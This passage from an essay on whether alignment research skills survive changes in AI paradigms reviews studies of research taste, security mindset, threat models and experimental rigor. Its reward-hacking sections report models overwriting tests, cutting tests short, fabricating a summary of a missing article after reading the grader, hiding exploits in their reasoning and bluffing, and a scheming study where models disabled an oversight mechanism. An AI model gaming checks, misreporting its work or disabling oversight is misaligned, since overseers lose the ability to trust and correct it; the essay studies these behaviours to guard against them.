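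This is a sensible way to judge research if one expects the foundations to change, but feedback is rare. Someone choosing projects finds out a few times a year how well they chose, while someone trying to pick the work that future paradigms will build on may find out only once or twice in a career. If taste comes from examples, this kind of taste should be the slowest to learn and the easiest to be confidently wrong about.

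### Do safety researchers agree about proposals?

These arguments all rest on experience. Researchers have recently begun to test such judgments directly, mostly to see whether AI models can make them, and some tests include human experts for comparison.

The test closest to alignment is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, on AI safety research. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to compare research proposals. The researchers came from MATS, a training program for people entering the field, and Constellation, an independent research center. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Most of the questions derived from real proposals for four-month projects. One was how to anticipate attacks that a safeguard's designers never thought to test.

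Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took the proposal that one researcher preferred and checked whether the researchers in the other pair preferred it too. Before the discussions, they did so 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68 percent on judgments that a researcher had made with strong confidence, but only 65 of 353 comparisons were of this kind. Discussion alone doesn't explain the higher figure, since agreement across all levels of confidence was 49 percent afterwards.

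For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They also capped how often a proposal could appear, because one proposal would otherwise have been in 40 of 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores matched the chosen answer in an estimated 77 percent of cases, based on 85 of the pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. These figures cover only the clearest cases, and working researchers also have to judge less clear ones.

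The test measures agreement, and nobody carried out the projects to see which ones succeeded. Some assumptions are needed to get from agreement to accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 53 percent corresponds to q = 0.62, and agreement of 77 percent to q = 0.87. So researchers who seem to agree very little could still be choosing noticeably better than chance. But it is doubtful that their judgments are independent. People who work in the same small field and read the same papers probably share some mistaken expectations, which would make them agree more often without being right more often.

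The recorded discussions give better evidence on whether taste is specific to a field. Researchers disagreed most often, in 23 percent of cases, because they had different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize or how future AI systems would behave. In another 9 percent, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. A new paradigm would force people to relearn much of this. In 21 percent, researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and they could keep those weights whatever AI systems looked like. In a further 17 percent, somebody had misread the proposal.

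The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60 percent of the pairs, and all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 matched the researchers' choices on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. With so few pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points either way.

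### Can experts predict which idea will work?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used a harsher standard, the results of experiments that had already been run. They took pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and asked which one had done better on more of the paper's benchmarks. Their test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ended. They trained GPT-4.1 further (fine-tuning) on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers.

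The human experts judged only 45 of the test pairs, all from natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text. There were 25 experts, five for each of five topics. They had written an average of about 19 papers each, and 68 percent had published on the topic they judged. Even so, the majority vote of the five experts on each pair was right only 48.9 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model was right on 64.4 percent of the same pairs. It was right on 77 percent of the full test set, but the experts didn't judge the other pairs, so that figure can't be compared with theirs.

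The model got 29 of the 45 NLP pairs right, and the majority vote got 22. Taking the best expert on each topic would have given 27, although Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their scores on these same pairs, which inflates the total. The model's lead of two over the best individuals could easily be luck.

The experts seem to have had little shared sense of quality. Individual experts voted with their group's majority 75.1 percent of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the level of agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, so five people voting by coin toss would each match the majority about 69 percent of the time.

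The experts did share a preference for impressive mathematics. They often picked the more mathematically complex idea even when it was the worse one, while the fine-tuned model did not make this mistake. This preference doesn't depend on transformers, so bad taste of this kind could easily survive a change of paradigm, perhaps as well as good taste would.

If experts in the current paradigm can't predict which of two methods will perform better, they have little of that ability to lose when the paradigm changes. That conclusion shouldn't extend to taste as a whole. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgment and couldn't try anything out. They were choosing between methods for a goal that somebody else had set, so the test didn't measure taste in Olah's sense. Researchers had also already thought many of the ideas worth developing, and reviewers had accepted the papers, so hopeless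 ideas, which experts might spot easily, would mostly be missing from the sample.

GPT-4.1's improvement fits the view that taste comes from many examples with feedback. It scored 51.9 percent before fine-tuning and 77 percent after seeing the outcomes of 6,000 comparisons, far more than any researcher could obtain from their own projects. It also got 21 of 33 pairs right on unpublished projects, whose results it couldn't have seen. Wen and colleagues tested it for several shortcuts, such as favoring newer ideas or famous laboratories, and found only slight biases, but they can't rule out other shortcuts.

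### Comparing proposals with what a field went on to do

One can also judge ideas by whether other researchers took them up. An early-stage benchmark from 2025 ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by citation velocity, meaning how fast each paper gained citations over its first 15 months. Several leading models compared short descriptions of the ideas, and all were about equally bad at predicting the ranking. The correlation reached only 0.525 even when a model could read the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results. The benchmark had no human baseline, and its makers consider citation velocity a flawed measure. Doing well on the benchmark requires predicting what one's present colleagues will want to use, and they may want something quite different after a paradigm change.

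In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar standard to whole research communities. They collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models (AI models that predict how an environment will change). AI agents based on six language models used this literature to write more than 90,000 proposals. Zhong and colleagues then compared the proposals with papers published in each area between January and August 2026.

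The human level comes from comparing the 2026 papers with one another. On average, the agents reached about 26 percent of that level for the literature they cited, but only 18 percent for their ideas. The agents found the problems researchers were working on much more often than the approaches. Neither giving the agents more background information about the area nor having them write up to 17 times as many proposals made much difference.

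Zhong and colleagues' comparison among human papers is more useful for understanding human taste. They compared each paper with the five most similar ones in its area. Depending on the area, 19 to 28 percent of papers shared a problem with at least one of the five, but only 4 to 7 percent shared an approach. Some of this gap is inevitable, since an approach is more specific than a problem. Still, it suggests that researchers entering a new field could borrow some of their taste in problems from the people around them, but would have less help choosing an approach. The guide for newcomers recommends borrowing taste in problems, on the grounds that nobody chooses problems well at first.

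Eleven reviewers also rated 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing which were which. On a 0-to-100 scale, the proposals scored 20 points lower than the papers on expected success but only 4 points lower on presentation. Proposals that resembled no 2026 paper did worst, 26 points below papers that resembled no proposal. Zhong and colleagues infer that these proposals were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

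That inference may be premature. Reviewers guessed that an AI had written the document in 86 percent of proposal reviews and 39 percent of paper reviews, so many of them were not really blind and may have marked the proposals down for it. The papers also came from projects that people had completed and published, which should make the papers' ideas look more likely to succeed.

A larger problem is that a community can't do badly on this test, because its own papers set the human level. If most researchers in an area had spent 2026 on a dead end, a proposal that avoided it would have scored lower. This may not matter much for predicting ordinary progress, but a new paradigm could well begin with a direction that most of the field is ignoring, which is the sort of case Olah wants researchers to look for in the history of science.

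### Judging work outside a familiar field

None of these tests followed the same people through a change of paradigm, or compared how well they judged familiar and unfamiliar work. The nearest substitutes are tests of models. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021. After training on the same 6,000 pairs, it improved only from 45.0 to 53.7 percent, while GPT-4.1 reached 77 percent. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained from knowing more recent AI research as well as from reasoning better. If recent knowledge was the main cause, the result supports the essay's claim that taste needs constant renewal in a fast-moving field, but the experiment can't separate the effect of recent knowledge from that of better reasoning.

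Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found some evidence that research taste does carry over. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of ideas from public NLP leaderboards. It then picked the better-performing idea 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 without such training. They report that the ability transferred to 705 pairs from areas outside NLP, including speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties. So some of what makes a method succeed seems to be common to different uses of machine learning. But these were all machine learning methods competing on benchmarks, and a change in how developers build AI could be much bigger than the differences between these areas.

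A version of the TASTE procedure could test how well research taste carries over. Some of the ten researchers scored proposals outside their own area, and Baig and colleagues recommend matching proposals more closely to expertise to reduce disagreement. Deliberately assigning people proposals outside their expertise would show how much judgment they bring to an unfamiliar area, and repeating the test after six months or a year of work there would show how fast they learn the rest. Finding out who was right would also require carrying out a fair number of the proposals, at about four months each.

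## Do security mindset and threat-model reasoning apply whatever the AI system is?

Research taste seems to depend heavily on knowing a field. Security mindset seems more likely to last, because people already apply it to things as different as passwords and toys. In his blog essay *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls opening an ant farm that came without ants. The box held a card to fill in with an address, where the company would mail the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he gave.

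Schneier writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how someone could make them fail. He considers this habit far harder to teach than expertise in a particular area. One student in a security course got her car back from a dealership by giving only her last name, and wondered whether a thief could do the same. Working out the dealer's liability takes expertise, but Schneier thinks noticing the problem is the important step. That step could plausibly carry over from one kind of AI system to another.

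Some of Schneier's readers objected that good engineers study failure too. Another reader answered that engineers mostly study failures nobody intends, such as a flood weakening the soil under a building, while security deals with failures somebody is looking for.

### Listing attacks and arguing that a design is safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, shows why it matters whether inputs are random or chosen in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). A program in the dialogue accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, trying a billion random inputs a second would take around 10²²⁹¹ seconds to hit one, far longer than the universe has existed. Someone who understands the program might find one quickly.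 Yudkowsky thinks the adversary's intelligence matters less than whether something is selecting for bad outcomes. A training process can do that without any hostile intent.

He then distinguishes two levels of skill. At the lower level, which he calls ordinary paranoia, a programmer imagines attacks and blocks each one. For example, a programmer worried that an attacker will read the file of users' passwords might encrypt the file and hide the key, then encrypt that key and hide a second one, and so on up to seven keys. If each layer had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, all seven would fail once in ten million times. But if there is a 5 percent chance that an attacker can read the whole disk, the risk is at least 5 percent however many keys are on it.

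At the higher level, the programmer looks for an assumption to remove. The system can store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. An attacker who reads the file can't use its contents to log in, so security no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Yudkowsky would still protect the file as a second line of defense. He calls the argument for why a system is safe its safety-story, and he wants it to rest on as few assumptions as possible.

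His exercise for learning this is to write the story down as plain facts and ask whether one believes each of them. "Nobody can guess the password" won't do, because it only states what the designer hopes. A better version has two parts: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities), and no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. The chance of a correct guess is then at most

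10¹² / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0009,

or about 1 in 1,100. The limit on tries rests on further facts. If the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, and an attacker uses fewer than 300,000 connections for less than a month, that allows about 780 billion tries. A designer can check each of these numbers, and may find that many users have chosen "password".

Some industries already require written safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A new way of building AI would change the context, so developers would need to make a new argument, but it could take the same form.

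The habit also affects how people treat small surprises. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, discusses companies that sent email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, assuming replies would go nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and received bounced messages, some containing bank account details. Yudkowsky advises treating such an oddity as proof that a belief about the system was false, without first asking how likely an attack is. This is especially useful with an unfamiliar AI system, because many beliefs about it are still untested.

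A list of known attacks goes out of date along with the systems they work on. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Yudkowsky says that a careful programmer building something simple can look up the standard defenses, but someone building a very new kind of system has none to look up. Developers would also lack standard defenses in the first years of a new AI paradigm, so the ability to examine assumptions would be most useful when knowledge of particular attacks no longer helped.

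Yudkowsky describes this ability as a rare talent, separate from general intelligence and programming skill, but he offers no measurements, and he says he is "wildly guessing" that his exercise trains it. At least one reader suspected that the two levels are points on a continuum.

### Worst cases under any architecture

Alignment researchers have a reason to adopt a security mindset even if no outsider ever attacks their systems. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo argues that a focus on worst cases helps make research valuable for preventing misalignment. Most machine learning research tries to improve average performance, which rare failures hardly affect. A system that does something harmful in 1 of every 100,000 tasks behaves well 99.999 percent of the time, but at a million tasks a day it does harm about ten times a day.

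Ngo expects the worst behavior mainly when a model predicts that nobody will detect it, so ordinary testing could miss even more than this suggests. He compares the problem to cybersecurity. Ideally all software engineering would include security, but in practice security takes different skills and typically gets done only when it is some team's main priority.

Ngo's examples of worst-case research include adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors), AI control, and agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems. These fields require very different amounts of knowledge about current models, so the focus on worst cases can't be specific to one architecture. The failures do change, though. Ngo notes that the standard example of an adversarial attack used to be an altered picture that an image model misclassified. Jailbreaks, which get language models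 to ignore their developers' instructions, are now another common example, and he expects future attacks to make models try to cause harm. A researcher who knew which changes to a picture fooled an image model had a lot to learn about jailbreaks, but could start from the same question about the worst input an attacker might find.

A review of Ngo's post proposes replacing "worst-case" with "robust", meaning suitable for situations where even one failure is unacceptable. A fragile method is good enough when developers can fix each failure and try again. On this account, the need for security mindset depends on how much harm a failure would do, and developers don't need much of it under any paradigm if the harm is small.

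### Does training have an adversary?

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope doubts that computer security is the right model for alignment research. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he takes security mindset to assume that intuitions from computer security are good at predicting which alignment research will be difficult or valuable. He sees no reason to expect this, because machine learning behaves very differently. Swapping two nearby layers of a transformer does little damage, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. Researchers can also fine-tune copies of a model on separate tasks, add up the changes to their parameters, and get one model that is good at several of the tasks.

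These examples are a good reason not to borrow intuitions wholesale. But they mostly show that networks tolerate changes nobody chose for their harmful effect, whereas Yudkowsky's arithmetic is about systems that almost never fail at random but do fail when something searches for a failure.

Pope's other argument deals with the search directly. During training, he says, there is usually no intelligence looking for flaws in the developers' approach. A security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. An alignment technique that produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time is close to a full solution, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, doesn't change in order to defeat it. The number of attempts matters too. An attacker with 500 independent tries would get past a 99 percent filter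 with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

even without adapting, while a developer who uses the technique once has a 1 percent chance of failure.

Pope accepts that users attack deployed models and that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. He thinks researchers should aim to avoid creating a misaligned AI, since no approach is likely to withstand every hostile intelligence. He points out that people aren't perfectly robust either, since torture or starvation could make anyone act badly. But decent people try to avoid such situations, and he thinks it is far easier to build an AI that does the same than one that is immune to every attack.

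A commenter replied that security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system is "thinking back". On this view, a basic skill in alignment is to ask what happens to a proposal if the AI thinks about it. Pope answered that the mathematics of training doesn't think back. The commenter agreed, but said that training searches for a program that scores well, and that program might think back. Developers therefore need to consider that possibility when they choose what to reward.

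By the end, the two agreed that training isn't hostile and that a misaligned AI would be. They still seemed to disagree about how many of the possible choices of reward and training data lead to a misaligned AI. Pope thought large pretrained models had brought enormous progress, because they start with a better sense of how to generalize from limited instructions. That is a claim about how particular systems learn, so whether it is true could change if developers adopt a new method, such as one without pretraining.

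A situation can also be understood as adversarial even if the AI isn't hostile. *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?* describes a developer who deletes dangerous material from the training data. A capable enough learner might infer the missing material from what remains. The developer would then prefer a less capable AI, and the post treats that preference as the sign that the situation is adversarial. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* (2024) similarly identifies learning itself as the source of pressure, whether or not the system works against anyone. This makes security mindset relevant to any powerful learner, but it doesn't show that the learner will infer what was deleted.

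Reports from 2026, such as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, describe AI agents acting without authorization. These reports strengthen the case for asking early what a system might do against its developers' wishes, but they don't establish how often training produces systems that act against those wishes.

### A threat model, premise by premise

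A threat model breaks a general worry into claims that researchers can test separately. For example, reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole to get a high score, causes harm only if all five premises below are true.

| Premise | Does it hold for any optimizer? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The score sometimes rewards behavior the developers don't want. | Yes, if the score is an imperfect measure of the goal | Who or what gives the score determines where the flaws are |
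| The system can find such behavior, and it scores higher than the system's best honest attempt. | No | The system's abilities, its earlier training and the difficulty of the honest task |
| Pushing for a higher score favors the exploit. | Yes, once the system has found a better-scoring exploit | The amount of optimization determines how strong the effect is |
| The behavior continues in real use. | No | How the system generalizes |
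| Nobody notices and stops the behavior before it does harm. | No | What people can observe, and whether they recognize the problem |

The two general premises apply only to systems that optimize a score. A system that learns only by copying demonstrations is under much less pressure to exploit one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates the incentive to exploit a helper system, such as a reward model, as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward and low for imitation learning. These ratings are the paper's own judgments, but they follow from how the two methods work.

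### The same threat in three kinds of system

In game-playing agents, the flaw was usually in a rule that a designer had written. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test games from 2017, includes a boat race in which an agent earns points for entering arrow tiles. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can also collect points by stepping on and off the same tile, which anyone watching can see is wrong.

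Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave these games to language models as text, without explaining the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell into the back-and-forth loop, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Qwen also earned more of the visible points, averaging 24.1 to GPT-5-mini's 9.4. GPT-5-mini had therefore settled for the nearest points, whereas the threat model would require it to give up laps for a higher score. Better exploration might have fixed this, but it would make an exploit that does raise the score easier to find.

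Two other games show how easily an observer can misread a result. One offers a shortcut through a hazardous area, with a supervisor present in only some rounds. All four models tested preferred the shortcut either way, so the game gave no sign that they behaved better when watched. In a game about accepting interruption, the Qwen model did very well on the hidden safety score, but its reasoning showed that it had walked into the interruption tile because it mistook the tile for an item to collect.

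With RLHF-trained chatbots, the flaw is usually in the reward model, and the typical exploit is a flattering wrong answer. Human observation helps less here because the observers may like the answer too. The threat does not require a separate reward model. Çağatan and Zhao cite research that found similar over-optimization with direct preference optimization, which defines a reward only implicitly. A researcher who assumed that a separate reward model was necessary might have ruled the threat out.

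Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through problems at length, often scoring them with a program that checks the answer. Some models exploit this program by overwriting the tests or writing code that ends the test early. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which models could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model has to complete several written tasks, but the file for one task is empty and the program checks only the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of the missing article.

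Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited its instructions more often, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. Averaged across models, the increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. This is evidence that the behavior continues outside training, but they couldn't tell whether the models had learned particular exploits or whether their style of reasoning made exploits more likely. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since some models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat before this training.

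Telling models not to use the relevant exploit reduced the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, but didn't eliminate it. The instructions named the exact exploit, which developers often can't do in real use because they don't know all the exploits.

Other scoring methods have their own flaws. According to *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), reasoning models can satisfy a checking program by exploiting its unstated assumptions about what counts as correct. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model graded answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria it newly marked as met, the share rejected by a panel of stronger judges rose during training from 39 to 65 percent for medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent for science questions. A stronger grader reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The scoring in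 *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) rewards a model for claiming without proof that a statement is derivable or a program is correct, so the model can exploit it by bluffing.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that a model's written reasoning often hides or disguises the exploit, so people who read the reasoning may still miss it.

### Which premises are true this time?

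Even within one paradigm, small changes in training can determine whether the threat is real. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models solve arithmetic puzzles but can also cheat by tampering with the test. When about 1 percent of the examples in an earlier training stage showed cheating, large models cheated nearly 100 percent of the time after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, while models that skipped that stage did not.

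*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used a version of the same puzzle with far more bad examples, since 10 percent of its human demonstrations contained cheating. But it used them differently. Training rewarded the model both for passing the test and, through a learned reward, for giving answers that resembled the demonstrations. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained on a perfect reward, with very little cheating. The paper warns that its method won't always prevent reward hacking, but the two results together suggest that the share of bad examples is a poor guide to the danger unless one also knows how training uses them.

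One can write the overall risk as a product, in which each factor is the probability that a premise holds if the ones before it do:

P(harm) = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅.

Suppose a researcher learns from current models that a system has a 0.8 chance of finding a profitable exploit, and a new training method lowers that chance to 0.1. If nothing else changes, anyone who keeps the old number will overestimate the risk eightfold. They could spend years guarding against the wrong thing. Security can also limit what a system does. Yudkowsky himself says that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does.

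The lasting part of the skill is finding an argument's premises, removing those it doesn't need, and devising a test for each of the rest. Researchers have to relearn which premises are true of the system they are studying, and experience in security doesn't supply that knowledge. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini told an audience of alignment researchers that he was probably among the people in the room who knew least about alignment, and he offered them a cautionary tale from his own field.

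The evidence for the lasting part has limits too. Game-playing agents, chatbots and reasoning models all learned from some kind of reward, so they don't show how well the list of premises would fit a system that learned in another way. The continuity is also easier to see in hindsight. Someone who understood the boat race in 2017 might not have predicted flattering chatbots, but they would have had a good idea of what to check. Some of those checks, such as giving a new system a test it can tamper with, are quick.

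## Do mathematical maturity and experimental rigor apply whatever the AI system is?

Finding the premises of an argument is also a large part of reading a proof. Mathematical maturity is the ability to do this in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, which is different from knowing many theorems. A mature reader tries a new definition on the smallest and most extreme cases. They check where a proof uses each assumption, to find assumptions it doesn't need and gaps where it relies on unstated ones. They also compare what the proof establishes with what its author claims for it. Writing mathematics takes other skills, such as turning a vague idea into a definition precise enough to prove things about, and abandoning the definition if it implies something absurd.

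Mathematical maturity and experimental rigor don't depend on how an AI system is built, and mathematical results also go out of date slowly. *Takeaways from 3 Years Working in Machine Learning* argues that many old ideas in mathematics and computer science remain broadly valid and are at worst inefficiently phrased. Machine learning has few lasting observations by comparison, because the systems it studies keep changing. Most of those that do last are only about what accuracy one can reach on a certain dataset with certain hardware.

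Mathematical maturity also seems to take longer to acquire than knowledge of current AI. One writer asked more than 20 AI safety researchers how to move into theoretical work, and heard that people without a mathematical background often struggle with subjects like linear algebra, while mathematicians rarely have trouble with machine learning. Most of the researchers also thought that theorists don't need the most advanced mathematics. Scott Garrabrant's work on logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, used fairly standard ideas from logic. These are impressions, though, and mathematicians who found machine learning hard may have left the field before the writer asked.

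### What the Telephone Theorem proves

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem is a useful example because he has explained which parts of it he expects to last. It takes its name from the game in which people whisper a message along a line. Suppose the message is a yes or a no, and each person gets it wrong 1 percent of the time. After n people, the message is right with probability

(1 + 0.98ⁿ) / 2.

The message has a 57 percent chance of being correct after 100 people, and after 500 it is no better than a coin toss. If nobody makes a mistake, it arrives intact however long the line is.

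More generally, let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version after n steps. Each version depends only on the one before it, so the information about the original can't increase along the way:

I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ … ≥ 0.

Here I(M₀; Mₙ) measures how much knowing Mₙ reduces one's uncertainty about M₀. A quantity that never rises and can't fall below zero has to level off. In the limit, each step passes on everything that is left. Wentworth shows that this requires some feature of the message to stay the same from step to step:

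fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

The proof is that if two versions carry the same information about the original, anyone who knew either version would assign the same probabilities to what the original was. Those probabilities are the feature that stays the same.

In a sealed box of gas, for example, collisions soon scramble the positions of the molecules, but the energy, the volume and the number of molecules don't change. Physicists describe a gas by these quantities or equivalent ones. Wentworth believes most of the abstractions people use are summaries of this kind.

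The feature may stay the same only approximately, as another of his examples shows. Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, with a random error of typical size σ in each, and throws the old one away. They then do the same with each new piece, over and over. Along any single line of copies, the error grows like σ√n, so the original length is eventually lost. But the average length of all 2ⁿ pieces has an error of only

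σ√(1 − 1/2ⁿ),

which never exceeds σ. The average preserves information that no single piece does.

The theorem relies on Wentworth's framework of probability and causal models. It assumes that one can cut a network of causes into successive layers, so that earlier layers affect later ones only through the layers in between. Wentworth expects his specific definition of redundant information to become obsolete, but he thinks the idea that abstractions summarize information repeated in many places will survive. He has shown that defining abstraction by redundancy picks out the same information as defining it by distance, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular definition. But both definitions use probability, so their agreement is less reassuring if probability turns out to be the wrong foundation.

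Readers of the theorem showed mathematical maturity in their comments. One found the proof interesting but thought the result was close to a tautology, since it amounts to observing that one can't keep losing information forever. Another pointed out that the theorem holds fixed the thing to be predicted, whereas a useful abstraction has to help predict many distant things at once. The second objection requires no knowledge of AI and would be worth raising again about whatever replaces the theorem.

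### Correct theorems about the wrong system

A mathematical result can remain true after it stops being relevant. The formula for the best possible solution in RLHF will always be correct, but it would be of little use if developers stopped training models that way. Likewise, a theorem about agents that maximize a fixed goal is of little use for understanding systems that don't. Neither human nor machine skill at proving theorems can make up for proving them about the wrong system. Experiments have a small advantage because they at least involve a system that somebody has built.

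One way to keep mathematical work relevant across AI systems is to prove things about the world instead of the AI, as Wentworth does in his research on natural abstraction. His Telephone Theorem, for example, doesn't involve AI. If most details about a toaster never reach the other side of the room, no system there can use them, whether it is a transformer, a person or something not yet invented. Any capable system has to deal with the same world, so Wentworth hopes that facts about which information is available at a distance will remain relevant.

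One reader objected that every pixel in a person's field of view counts as information that has traveled some distance, but the person's picture of the world contains far less information. The theorem therefore limits what a system could know about distant things, but the limit may be too loose to reveal much about what the system represents. The theorem also doesn't imply that capable systems will organize their knowledge around the same summaries people use, which is the claim that matters for alignment. Researchers can only check that claim by looking at real systems.

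Another reader objected that alignment research has to include a plan for preventing a disaster, not just a description of reality. Wentworth compared this to planning a vacation in Australia. A traveler has to arrange flights and hotels in advance, but can easily work out how to get from the airport terminal to the rental car center on arrival. If understanding reality is the hard part of alignment, theorists can concentrate on it and leave the rest for later. Researchers who think the hard part is in the details of how a particular system learns have less reason to accept this argument.

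The writer who talked to theorists reported a similar uncertainty. Theoretical methods might produce results that apply beyond current systems, but nobody knows whether such general solutions exist, and theorists get little feedback on their progress. Proofs do provide some feedback, because once an idea is precise enough to prove surprising things about, those results can show that its inventor was wrong. This rarely happens while the idea is vague.

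### What makes an experiment rigorous

Experimental rigor consists of a few practices that make it harder for researchers to fool themselves. Suppose someone claims that a new training method makes a model more honest.

- **A hypothesis that can fail:** the researcher decides in advance which results would count against the claim.
- **A baseline:** they measure how honest the model was before training, and how well a trivial strategy scores, such as always answering "I'm not sure".
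- **A control:** they train another copy for just as long on unrelated material, in case any extra training has the same effect.
- **An ablation:** they remove one part of the method at a time to find out which parts matter.
- **An uncertainty estimate:** they work out how much the result could have differed by chance.

These practices are useful for studying very different subjects. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers recorded the most impressive cases without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance.

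The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that apes could learn language, recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting signs. For the other signs, he considered a more mundane explanation than language, that Nim kept signing until he got what he wanted. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

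Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of suitable controls. In one experiment they describe, researchers told models to achieve their goal at all costs and that "Nothing else matters", and some models then disabled an oversight mechanism. Researchers would have to run the same scenario without that instruction to find out how much of this behavior came from the models' own tendencies. Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

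The habit of looking for a more mundane explanation is useful in studying both chimpanzees and language models, but thinking of the right explanation takes knowledge of the subject. Terrace had to watch how trainers behaved around Nim, and someone studying language models has to know how strongly the wording of a prompt affects them. Psychologists have studied the separate question of whether people who learn this habit in one subject actually use it in another.

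### Is a seven-point difference real?

Suppose one model answers 62 percent of 200 test questions correctly and another answers 55 percent of a different 200. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible ones. The standard error of a score s on n questions, which is the typical size of its random error, is then

√(s(1 − s)/n).

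This gives 3.4 points for the first model and 3.5 for the second. The standard error of the difference is

√(3.4² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.9 points.

The 95 percent interval is 7 ± 1.96 × 4.9, or about −3 to 17 points, so the second model could be as good as the first, or slightly better. The calculation would be the same for two image classifiers, two students or two AI systems of a kind that doesn't exist yet.

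A better experiment would give both models the same 200 questions. Suppose both models answer 92 questions correctly, both miss 58, only the first gets another 32 right, and only the second gets the remaining 18 right. The scores are still 62 and 55 percent, but only the 50 questions on which the models differ affect the comparison. Miller's formula for paired results gives the difference a standard error of 3.5 points and an interval from just above 0 to about 14 points.

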